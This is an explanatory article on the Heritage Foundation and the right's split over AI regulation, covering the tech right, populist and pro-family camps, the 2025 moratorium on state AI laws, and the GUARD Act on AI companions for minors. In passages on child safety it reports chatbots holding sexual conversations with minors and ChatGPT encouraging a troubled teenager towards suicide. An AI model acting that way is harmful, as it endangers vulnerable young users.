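# The Heritage Foundation and the Conservative Split over AI

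## The camps on the right and where Heritage stood before 2025

The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank in Washington, founded in 1973. It writes policy proposals for Republican lawmakers and presidents, and Kevin Roberts has led it since 2021. A separate lobbying arm, Heritage Action, can endorse bills and press members of Congress on votes. Heritage is best known for Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump administration. The plan angered Trump's own camp so much that its director, Paul Dans, stepped down in July 2024, according to Swenson and Mascaro (2024) in *Heritage Foundation’s Project 2025 director steps down after blowback from Trump camp*. Heritage also started a news outlet, The Daily Signal, in 2014. On June 3, 2024, Bluey (2024) announced in *Independent and Ambitious* that the outlet had become independent, with its own board, and would complete the split over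 the next month. Its articles since then are not Heritage publications.

The Heritage Foundation (2020) lists the principles behind its work as free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom, traditional values and a strong national defense. A conservative can hold all five at once on most subjects, but AI makes that harder. An investor who wants no state regulation of AI can cite Heritage's commitment to free enterprise, and a mother who wants to keep chatbots away from her son can cite its commitment to traditional values. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, traces the quarrel back to the early 1960s, when the theorist Frank Meyer argued that libertarians and traditionalists belonged in one movement because they faced a common enemy. Heritage's list more or less follows Meyer in combining the two groups' principles.

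### The tech right

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want AI to develop quickly under few legal limits. Its best-known members are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, an investor who was the White House "AI czar" until 2026.

Andreessen's case starts from a May 2024 meeting in Washington, where he and his partner Ben Horowitz raised their worries about AI policy with senior White House staff. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints the account he gave Ross Douthat of the New York Times in January 2025. He said the staff told them that AI would be limited to two or three large companies under direct government control, with no startups. Andreessen objected that nobody could ban open-source AI, because it is only mathematics and code on the internet. He says the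 staff answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to mathematics.

This is one participant's memory of a private conversation. Andreessen told the story to support his broader charge that the administration had been trying to "kill A.I.", which Douthat had questioned. Douthat pointed out that the Biden administration would have said it wanted America to lead in AI while keeping dangerous technology from the country's enemies. Andreessen answered with the example of cryptocurrency before describing the meeting. He said that regulators never defined the rules for crypto companies but sued them, or gave public notice that they might, which was enough to finish a young firm, and that founders lost their bank accounts. He expected AI to get the same treatment, and he gives this as the reason he went into politics. MRC Free Speech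 America (2026), an advocacy group, was still retelling the story of the meeting in March of that year, after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of the AI company Anthropic.

The theory behind the grievance doesn't depend on what anyone said in May 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published it that July in *The Little Tech Agenda*, without mentioning the meeting. They argue that successful companies try to keep new competitors out. These companies have the money and lobbyists to handle complicated rules, and startups don't, so regulation tends to produce a cartel protected by the government. If that is right, a law meant to restrain Big Tech may help it take over the market. It's a good argument for a conservative audience, because it uses the populists' own dislike of monopoly against their remedy. But the incumbents haven't behaved quite as the theory predicts,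 at least on state laws. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google had led months of lobbying for Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, alongside Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups.

Andreessen also discussed jobs in a January 2025 interview at the Hoover Institution. He argued that technological change should be measured by productivity growth, meaning how much more an economy produces from the same inputs. He reckoned it was two or three times higher between 1920 and 1970 than it has been since. When productivity rises, something that cost $100 comes to cost $80, and buyers spend the difference on new things, which creates jobs for the people who make them. Without growth, he argued, one group can gain only by taking from another, and politics turns bitter. He called "no growth" the enemy and rapid change the cure for populism of both left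 and right. His account of how productivity growth creates jobs is standard economics, but it describes the whole economy over decades, and he grants that a fast-growing economy destroys jobs as well as creating them. He has since become blunter, and Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, quotes him in 2026 calling stories of job losses from AI "all fake".

Sacks, speaking as an official, argued mostly about state regulation. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that fifty states were running in fifty directions and that small companies would find it hardest to comply with them all. The usual remedy for this problem, known in policy circles as the patchwork argument, is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer gave Congress the standard figures of more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across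 the country, almost 50 of them in California. Because bills are not laws, the count is a poor guide to what any company would have to do. California's S.B. 53, one of the statutes Sacks singled out, is a weak example of a burden on startups because, as MeriTalk noted, it requires large AI developers to report on their safety measures. Sacks also had a political objection, as he thought laws like California's and Colorado's would push developers towards "woke AI".

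The tech right's strongest argument to other conservatives is that regulation could make America lose the AI race to China. Sacks wrote that a confusing patchwork of state rules would have that result, in a piece summarized by MRC Free Speech America (2025), though he would have let states keep regulating for child safety and local AI infrastructure. By June 2026, he had left office. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he estimated the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it if an agency had to approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. If the lead really is that short, even a modest delay matters. But the argument doesn't settle which rules would cause a delay, and having to check a chatbot user's age is a very different burden from having to get a license before training a model.

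### Populists and social conservatives

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an essay from mid-2026, puts everyone who distrusts the AI industry into one camp, the skeptics. These skeptics share platforms and often use the same wording, but they fall into two groups whose different reasons affect what each will accept in a bargain. Populist AI skeptics worry about workers and power. The pro-family camp judges a technology by its effect on marriage, children and human dignity.

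Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is the leading populist in Congress. Hawley (2023), in *Hawley Delivers Speech at the Heritage Foundation Leadership Summit*, thanked the foundation for inspiring his interest in policy when he was an intern there in 2000. He made his fullest early statement on AI on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), an annual gathering in Washington. That evening, the heads of the largest technology companies dined with Trump at the White House.

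In extracts published by his office as *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), Hawley began from the idea that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He argued that many of the people building AI believe in transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape the limits of human nature, and that people who think this way have little regard for ordinary human beings. He also argued that AI makes the most powerful people in the world more powerful and could put millions out of work. On job losses, he cited one chief executive in the industry who had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone within five years.

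Hawley cited existing cases, not just forecasts, when he discussed children. He said that Meta's internal documents had permitted its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with minors, and that ChatGPT had encouraged a troubled teenager towards suicide. He wanted enforceable technical standards for chatbots that talk to minors, and serious consideration of age verification, which would legally require services to establish whether a user is a minor. The Blaze also quotes him calling for property rights in personal data, liability for companies that use it, and full repeal of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley would rather let citizens sue AI companies than build an agency to supervise them, which makes his program easier for a small-government conservative to accept than the rhetoric suggests. But none of these measures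 does much for workers who lose their jobs, whom his office featured in the headline.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of the *War Room* show, is concerned mainly with concentrated power. In OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), he named two sets of oligarchs, one on Wall Street and one in Silicon Valley, and objected to the wealth and power each had concentrated. He calls what the second group wants "technofeudalism" and denies that its members are conservatives. In a New York Times interview excerpted in Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'*, he described Andreessen and the rest as progressives who converted on election night in November 2024, once they saw who had won. He has the date wrong for Andreessen, who endorsed Trump that summer and gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting him, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI,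 Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. But Bannon's suspicion that the alliance is one of convenience isn't unreasonable, since Andreessen had backed almost every Democratic nominee since Bill Clinton.

Bannon argues that AI and robots may eliminate working-class jobs before the country can prepare anyone for the change, and that the people who lose them will be the people who elected Trump. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, relaying a December 2025 Axios report, describes his warning that fast, lightly regulated expansion could destroy the presidency. Andreessen's productivity argument doesn't really answer this, because a boom that arrives ten years after the layoffs won't help a laid-off worker of fifty-five or a president facing an election. Bannon isn't against all AI. City Journal quotes him as wanting it built by people who put the country and its citizens first.

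The pro-family camp was at the same conference. Brad Littlejohn, a Christian writer then at the populist think tank American Compass, described the scene in WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. Rachel Bovard, who organized the event, said in the opening speech that there could be no "transhuman conservatism". A psychology professor called AI developers traitors to the nation. A panel on technology and the family was calmer. Tim Estes, who runs an AI company, attacked the industry's business model, not the technology. Littlejohn thought this distinction was right because people can still steer AI, and politics exists to decide where. Michael Toscano, an advocate of child safety online, borrowed the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea that when markets start to treat people as instruments, society organizes to defend itself. He wanted the Trump administration to bring both movements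 inside the government and make them negotiate.

The tech right would give up relatively little in a deal with this camp. Sacks had already offered to leave child safety to the states. A rule that keeps AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) away from minors would hurt some companies' sales, but it wouldn't slow the training of new models. Populists who object to the concentration of power would get almost nothing from it.

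### The undecided middle

Most elected Republicans belong to none of these groups. An essay in The American Conservative compares their outlook to that of the Chamber of Commerce, which favors business and growth and opposes regulation but listens to complaints. The essay says that some, such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, have thought hard about the trade-offs, but that the median Republican lawmaker hasn't thought much about AI policy. These members usually side with the optimists and make minor concessions. For example, voters dislike data centers, so these members ask the companies to pay more for electricity but decline to restrict construction.

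The camps can shift quickly. In the summer of 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said he "could kinda go both ways" on a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

The essay acknowledges that the division into camps breaks down on some questions. Both the skeptics and the optimists include people who want the government to take ownership stakes in AI companies and people who are appalled by the idea. The camps fit the debate over advanced chip exports even less well. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, favor selling the chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are friendly to AI and hawkish on China, oppose it. Sacks's position is odd, since he thinks every month of the American lead counts. At the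 least, "beating China" can mean different policies, and Heritage, which counts national defense among its founding purposes, can't simply adopt the tech right's position on AI.

### Heritage's technology work to the end of 2024

Heritage first approached AI as a matter of national defense, with the Chinese government as the adversary. On May 11, 2020, it announced a Center for Technology Policy within its institute for national security and foreign policy. The center's first director, Klon Kitchen, had been national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska before joining Heritage in 2018. He was known for his work on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which he called an extension of the Chinese government. Kay C. James, then Heritage's president, also mentioned guardrails to make sure people used AI ethically, in a list that included data privacy and economic growth.

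In the same announcement, Heritage says that donations never influence its recommendations, but it doesn't specifically address money from technology companies.

Under Kara Frederick, Heritage's technology work turned to California's big technology companies. Frederick had helped create Facebook's counterterrorism analysis program and had worked on digital surveillance at another Washington think tank. The biography that the U.S. Congress published for her appearance in April 2024 lists her as director of Heritage's Tech Policy Center, as the unit was by then called, and puts "Big Tech" first among her research subjects. Her 2022 Heritage paper, *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism*, set out her program and argued that a few companies had gained the power to silence conservatives. A free-market think tank would probably not have used that title ten years earlier. The paper's position was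 closer to Hawley's than to the investors', but it concerned speech, and most people had not yet used a chatbot.

Project 2025's policy book, *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), reflects the same outlook. Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote the chapter on that agency. He wanted it to narrow platforms' protection under Section 230, and he wanted large technology companies to pay into the fund that subsidizes rural telephone and internet service. On AI, he focused on China and called for a plan to stop American firms from aiding Chinese AI development, for instance by renting out cloud computing. Because Heritage published the book, it is better evidence of Heritage's position than a staff member's opinion piece, although each chapter has its own author.

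Frederick turned to AI itself in a July 2024 talk at NatCon. She said that conservatives needed an "affirmative vision for AI", and Pero (2024) reported its contents in *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers*. She wanted the United States to put American values into the technology it exports, to counter Chinese language models with socialist values built in. She also wanted a digital bill of rights to protect the ability of families and individuals "to process and compute as they see fit". She added that human beings are the image bearers of God and can bend the machines to their will.

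Every camp could have found something to applaud in Frederick's speech. Sacks would later make the same argument about China from the White House, and a right to compute would protect startup founders from regulators at least as well as it would protect families from Google. The theological arguments were those of social conservatives. But the speech was by one staff member and did not commit Heritage to any bill. In Pero's account, Frederick did not discuss jobs or whether the federal government should override state AI laws, a question Congress would be fighting over within a year.

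## The family agenda and the fight over state AI laws, 2025

In the last week of January 2025, just after Trump returned to office, Heritage endorsed a technology program centered on the family rather than on China or censorship. Emma Waters, a researcher at Heritage's center for life, religion and family, helped write the two documents behind it.

### The January agenda

Waters wrote the earlier one, an essay titled *Stop Hacking Humans*, with Brad Littlejohn and Clare Morell, both then at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. The New Atlantis published it on January 27. The essay tests any new technology by asking whether it heals a human ability or "hacks" human nature by finding a way around it. It defines a hack as a technique that could satisfy a real human desire by bypassing ordinary human functions, and that brings pleasure or profit now while threatening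 the health of the person and of society later. Under this test, painkillers are reasonable while an injury heals, but someone who takes oxycodone for life has given up on getting better.

A car also satisfies a real desire by bypassing an ordinary human function, so the test depends almost entirely on whether the long-term harm is real. Judging that requires a forecast, so two conservatives who accept the test could still disagree about a particular product.

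The three writers make much of their case in free-market terms. Addiction, they argue, is a cost that a company imposes on its customer's future self, much as a polluter imposes costs on the neighbors. They want government to channel innovation as engineers channel a river. As an example, they cite George W. Bush's ban on federal funding for research that destroyed human embryos, after which scientists learned to make stem cells from adult tissue. The example is weaker than they suggest, because Shinya Yamanaka did the decisive work in Kyoto, where American funding rules didn't apply.

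Their proposals included reform of Section 230, age verification and parental consent for addictive online content, and a federal task force on screens in classrooms. They also wanted more money for medicine that treats the causes of infertility, and legal barriers to assisted suicide. They mentioned AI only briefly, mostly as a source of artificial partners and a substitute for thinking.

The second document was a declaration, published in the religious magazine First Things on January 29. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jon Askonas of the Catholic University of America wrote it with the three essayists. Catholic News Agency's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing* (2025) named four think tanks as sponsors of the wider initiative: Toscano's institute, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the Foundation for American Innovation and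 Heritage.

In *A Future for the Family*, Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test than the essay's. They wrote that technology becomes dangerous when it threatens to replace other human goods instead of supplementing them. Several of their ten principles bear on AI. They opposed AI sexual companions and deepfakes, and they wanted citizens to own their data, as Hawley does. They also favored open-source software, which Andreessen could also have supported. They preferred technology that improves workers' skills to technology that replaces workers, and proposed to "balance the pace of automation" by investing in retraining and job recovery, which is much milder than limiting automation itself.

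The 28 signatories included Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, and Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass. No technology executive signed. The two signatories from Heritage were its president, Kevin Roberts, and Christopher DeMuth, a fellow who also chaired NatCon. In a press release from the Heritage Foundation (2025), Roberts said entrepreneurs and regulators must put the family ahead of "bureaucratic, corporate, and even military interests", and he called automation a threat to American jobs. This was a change of emphasis for Heritage, which five years earlier had housed its first technology center inside its national security institute. Heritage also endorsed the principles as an institution, but it did not endorse any bill.

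By June 2025, Heritage was calling its technology unit the Center for Technology and the Human Person, though some staff biographies still used the old name, Tech Policy Center. The phrase "the human person" recurs throughout the declaration.

### How the moratorium worked

The agenda assumed that governments would pass laws on technology, and in 2025 most of the governments doing so were states. In May, House Republicans included a provision in their budget bill, Section 43201, that would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text in Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation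 heads to US Senate*.

The phrase "automated decision systems" worried child-safety advocates. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), an explainer sympathetic to the proposal, quotes the definition. It covered any calculation based on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A bank's formula for ranking loan applicants would qualify, even if the bank didn't consider it AI. The software that picks the next video in a teenager's feed arguably would too.

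States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. Shortly before the vote, the House also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. States could therefore have applied a general law against deceiving consumers to a chatbot, but they probably could not have enforced a civil rule written only for chatbots.

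Putting all this in a budget bill meant the Senate could pass it with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions out of such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal money. On June 5, the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, released a version that added $500 million to BEAD, the federal program for extending broadband. Only states that paused their AI regulation would be eligible, as Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) explained.

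The government had already promised BEAD's $42.45 billion to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) found that the new text would let the Commerce Department take back grants from states that did not comply. On June 25, Cruz rewrote the provision as a voluntary "temporary pause", and the Senate parliamentarian allowed it into the bill. Cruz insisted that the existing grants were safe, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the two were still arguing on June 30.

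Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes how the deal collapsed during the Senate's long session of votes on amendments. Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the provision, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. Cruz himself voted to strike it (The Washington Times, 2025), so the margin surely overstates how many senators objected to preemption itself.

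### Cochrane's case against it

Daniel Cochrane, a senior research associate at Heritage's technology center, attacked the moratorium in a Fox News article, *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025), the day after the first Senate text came out. He first objected to the moratorium's breadth. At least 12 states had passed laws requiring parental consent or age verification for minors on social media. Platforms such as TikTok and Instagram run on recommendation engines, so a court could easily read those laws as regulating automated decision systems. Techdirt, a blog critical of such laws, had made much the same argument in May in *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025).

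The danger was real, but greater for some laws than for others. A law that requires a parent's consent before a child opens an account applies whether the platform sorts its posts by algorithm or by date, so the exception for equal treatment might have protected it. New York's SAFE for Kids Act looks far more exposed, because it requires parental consent for the algorithmic feed itself.

Cochrane also objected on grounds of federalism. He argued that states reveal which rules work by trying different ones and competing with one another, and that this matters most when a technology is changing fast. He pointed to Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI clones of their voices, and to a Utah law that makes companies tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI. The history of electricity supports him, because nobody in the 1880s could have correctly divided authority over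 it among cities, states and Congress. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) recounts how cities regulated electric power first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress stepped in for interstate sales in 1935.

His argument about workers is the weakest part of the article. He cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment as high as 20% within five years. He also quoted Vance's promise, in a Paris speech, of policies that would make workers more productive and better paid, and said this would be "nearly impossible" without the states. But apart from the protection for musicians, none of the state laws he named helps people who lose their jobs.

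The objection underlying these complaints was that Congress would remove state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, agrees and considers such a broad ban without federal safeguards unprecedented.

Cochrane still opposed some state regulation. He accused California and Colorado of imposing "European-style" rules that hurt open-source developers and "Little Tech", Andreessen's term for startups. He asked Congress for narrow limits that would stop other states from copying those two, so he and Sacks wanted to block some of the same laws. He also defended the states' freedom to act only "absent a comprehensive federal AI framework", which suggests he might accept broader preemption if Congress wrote such a framework first. The article gives no test for distinguishing a bad Colorado-style law from a commonsense safeguard, and any narrow preemption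 bill would need one.

### Tutor's arithmetic

Annie Chestnut Tutor, a policy analyst at the same center, wrote about the broadband money in a June 28 opinion piece for The Daily Signal, *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (Tutor, 2025). She argued that the Senate version would restrain the wrong states. California, with a budget of $325 billion, could turn down its BEAD money and keep regulating, but a small state with a budget of $4 billion could not, and many small states are conservative.

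If the fifty states had shared the $42.45 billion equally, each would have received about $850 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of California's budget and more than a fifth of the small state's. This calculation exaggerates the pressure on states, because the actual shares were unequal and the grants were one-time payments, while budgets are annual. Still, the pressure would have been greater on the small state than on California, which is awkward for the moratorium's supporters because their main complaint was about California.

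This depends on Cantwell being right about the money. If Cruz was right and only the new $500 million was at stake, an equal share would be $10 million, or 0.25 percent of the small state's budget. The state could refuse that about as easily as California could refuse $850 million.

Tutor also wrote that 38 states had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated images, and that the other 12 could not do so if they took the money. The claim about the other 12 was less certain, because the House version had exempted laws with criminal penalties, which such laws normally carry, and she didn't say whether that exemption still applied.

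### What supporters said in reply

Supporters had answers to much of this. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio objected to a patchwork of state laws, telling Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that regulating interstate commerce is Congress's job. Frazier and Thierer illustrated the point Sacks would later make about small companies with bills pending in New York and Illinois. Each bill would have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. The two argued that developers might be able to bear one such law, but that the costs of several would add up. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported the moratorium.

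They also denied that the moratorium would leave AI unregulated, since laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply. A state worried about discrimination in lending, for example, could strengthen its general rules for all automated lending systems instead of singling out AI. But such a rule might itself count as regulating "automated decision systems" under the moratorium. And it is hard to think of a non-AI product similar enough to AI companions for a neutral law to cover both.

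Frazier and Thierer also cited precedents, including the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress overrode state rules without writing new federal ones. Bullock answers that the act covered only airlines' rates, routes and services. It left alone state laws on airport zoning, airlines' liability for damaged luggage, and much else.

According to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, the same two writers argued in Lawfare that a mass of state bills could hold American companies back just as competition with China was intensifying. Tutor replied that the moratorium would stop Texas, Tennessee and Utah, not China, but that doesn't answer the claim that state laws slow American developers. Bullock answered it in November 2025, finding that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, which makes any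 ground lost to China speculative. He grants, though, that a bad early rule can be hard to undo.

### Heritage Action and the budget bill

People on both sides treated Cochrane's article as Heritage's own position. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, circulated a Bloomberg passage that counted Heritage among the "hardline conservative critics" of the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted two of Cochrane's sentences and credited them to the foundation. Heritage had republished the article on its website as commentary under his name, a weaker commitment than the January press release. Tutor's piece ran in an outlet that Heritage no longer owned.

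Meanwhile, Heritage's lobbying arm, Heritage Action, was supporting the bill that contained the moratorium. Dupré accused Heritage of inconsistency in *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety*, an article for the technology site Futurism. On a Heritage podcast in May, Wesley Hodges, the acting director of the technology center, had condemned Meta over chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors. He called it "ridiculous" to rely on such apps without safeguards. Dupré wrote that the bill would stop states from requiring any safeguards.

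The dates support her account, with some qualifications. Heritage Action had praised parts of the House bill but did not score the House vote in May, meaning it did not count the vote in its public ratings of lawmakers. The Daily Signal's *Trump's Rescissions Package Becomes First Heritage Action Key Vote of Session* (2025) reported that the group's first scored vote of the session was on June 12, on an unrelated package of spending cuts. Dupré's article was circulating by June 26. Four days later, with the moratorium still in the text, Heritage Action urged senators to pass the Senate bill.

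In *Heritage Action Endorses Senate's Big Beautiful Bill*, Adams (2025) reported Heritage Action's reasons for the endorsement, which included taxes, the border, Medicaid work requirements and cutting off money for Planned Parenthood, but not AI. A lobby usually has to accept parts it dislikes in a bill this large, so the endorsement isn't evidence that Heritage Action wanted the moratorium.

Heritage Action had an easy way to object. On the same day, it scored an amendment on Medicaid, so it could also have scored the amendment to strike the moratorium, but its *Key Votes* lists no such vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, by contrast, called the moratorium a "poison pill" and said she could not vote for the bill if it stayed in. Roberts was president of both organizations, and in January he had signed a declaration that the law should direct technology towards the good of the family,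 but that aim came second when it competed with the rest of the Republican agenda.

### AI in schools

Heritage returned to the subject in August, when the Department of Education proposed to favor AI projects in some of its grant programs. On August 20, Tutor sent the department a comment on behalf of the technology center, in which the Heritage Foundation (2025) welcomed the proposal but asked the department to remove large parts of it. She distinguished "tech ed", which teaches children how technology works, from "ed tech", which uses technology to teach other subjects. The center wanted the grants to pay for computer science courses and training for their teachers. It opposed training teachers of every subject to bring AI into their lessons.

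Tutor also asked the department to let parents opt out of AI tools and data collection, and to stop funding virtual tutors and teaching assistants. If the department kept funding them, the tools should be unable to start or prolong a conversation, and no child should be able to form a bond with one. A program trained only on algebra might be acceptable as a last resort. This applies the January test again, with the virtual tutor as a substitute for the teacher. But the comment accepted that software for spotting gaps in a pupil's learning may help, and that AI could relieve teachers of paperwork.

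Much of the research Tutor cited is about social media. Teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on it face twice the risk of poor mental health, and the average teenager spends over four. She called the harm "undeniable", but her evidence is a correlation, which may arise partly because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. She also argued that AI products for consumers share the addictive design of social media, which is plausible for a companion app but much less so for a program that sets algebra problems.

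The evidence on chatbots is more relevant. Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, concluded in April 2025 that minors should not use AI companions, after finding that age limits were easy to get around and sexual exchanges were easy to draw out. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked heavy daily use of chatbots to greater loneliness and dependence. Neither finding is about tutoring, and none of the research in the comment compares children who had an AI tutor with children who didn't.

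An MIT experiment on essay writing comes closest to schoolwork. Researchers assigned 54 students to write with ChatGPT, a search engine without AI, or no tools. Brain connectivity fell in the groups that used online tools, most of all with ChatGPT. Students who had first written unaided did better when they later got ChatGPT. The sample is small, and brain connectivity is not the same as learning. If the result holds, it is a reason to introduce AI after children can write without it, not to keep it out of schools. Tutor similarly cautioned against early exposure in elementary school but called college-level AI courses for advanced high school students "prudent".

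## Senators' AI bills and Heritage's part in them, 2025 to 2026

In an August 2025 comment, Tutor asked a government department to keep children from forming bonds with software. Two months later, Josh Hawley proposed a similar rule in a federal bill, and Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz followed with their own AI bills. Heritage shares many of these senators' aims, but there is no public record of Heritage or Heritage Action endorsing any of the three bills.

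### Ties to the senators

Heritage's strongest formal tie to any of the three senators is a vote recommendation that predates their AI bills. In 2024, Heritage Action announced that it would score senators' votes on a package combining the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) with an update to the children's privacy law, and it thanked Blackburn for leading the effort. KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable measures against harms to minors such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation.

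Scoring a vote is a serious commitment, because a senator who votes against Heritage Action's recommendation gets a worse conservative rating. But the package was about social media, and it never became law. Hagen reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) that a Senate committee unanimously approved a new version of KOSA in August 2026, after the House had passed a different one. Heritage Action's recommendation applied only to the 2024 vote.

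The other ties are weaker. Hawley's internship is a personal connection, and his summit speech is a joint event. Kara Frederick appeared before Congress eighteen months before Hawley introduced his chatbot bill. Senator Ben Sasse, Klon Kitchen's former employer, had left office before these bills were written.

On AI itself, the only link between Heritage and the senators is a shared position. In May 2025, Wesley Hodges of Heritage's technology center signed a declaration that called for regular outside audits of AI products and testing with minors before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*. His signature did not commit Heritage to a bill.

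### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with Katie Britt of Alabama and three Democrats. Mike Lee of Utah and six other senators had joined by December 10, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), a release from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee later replaced the whole text with a narrower version. Both texts appear in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025).

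The central provision bans AI companions for anyone under 18. A companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and that meets at least one of two further conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. This definition clearly covers a chatbot that plays a teenager's girlfriend and clearly excludes a program that can only discuss algebra.

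General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify, because teenagers confide in them too. *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China*, from the Institute for Family Studies, interpreted the original bill as barring minors from ChatGPT in its current form. Under the new definition, the courts would probably have to decide whether it does.

To enforce the ban, companies would have to verify that every user of a companion is an adult. The original bill required age checks for all chatbots. When the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the owners proved their age, for example with an identity document, a bank account or an age-checked account on a phone. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. They would have to repeat the checks periodically and could not sell or share the data.

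The disclosure rules cover all chatbots and users of every age. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to state that it is an AI and that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It could not claim to be human or a licensed professional.

The bill also creates two crimes. The first is for a company to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second applies to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or violence. The maximum fine for either is $250,000 per offense, up from $100,000 in the original bill, and neither carries a prison sentence. The committee narrowed the second crime, which originally covered users of any age and included chatbots that merely "encourage" suicide. Hawley usually uses that word to describe what chatbots have done.

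The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each breach of the companion ban, the age checks or the disclosure rules, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to stop the breach. The bill gives families no new right to sue, which is surprising from a senator who generally prefers lawsuits to regulators. It would not preempt state laws that protect users at least as well.

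The committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Hawley said the vote had overcome a last-minute lobbying campaign by the industry, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The same day, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a companion bill in the House.

The Senate bill has been on the calendar since May 11 and was still waiting for a floor vote at the end of June. By November, advocates were hoping to pass child-safety measures as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version of that bill includes a different Hawley measure, which would help victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The article doesn't mention the GUARD Act. If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

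### Objections to the bill

R Street, a free-market think tank, argued in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* that courts have rejected blanket age checks except in narrow cases such as pornography sites, and that the bill would cut minors off from much lawful speech. It also objected that every chatbot user would have to submit to an identity check or a face scan.

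R Street was writing about the original text. The committee has since addressed part of the privacy objection by limiting the checks to companions. The digital rights group EFF welcomed that change but still opposes the bill because adults would have to tie their use of a companion to their real identity. EFF also worries that a sympathetic customer service chatbot might count as a companion. That seems less likely, since the bill exempts chatbots that can't go beyond a narrow purpose.

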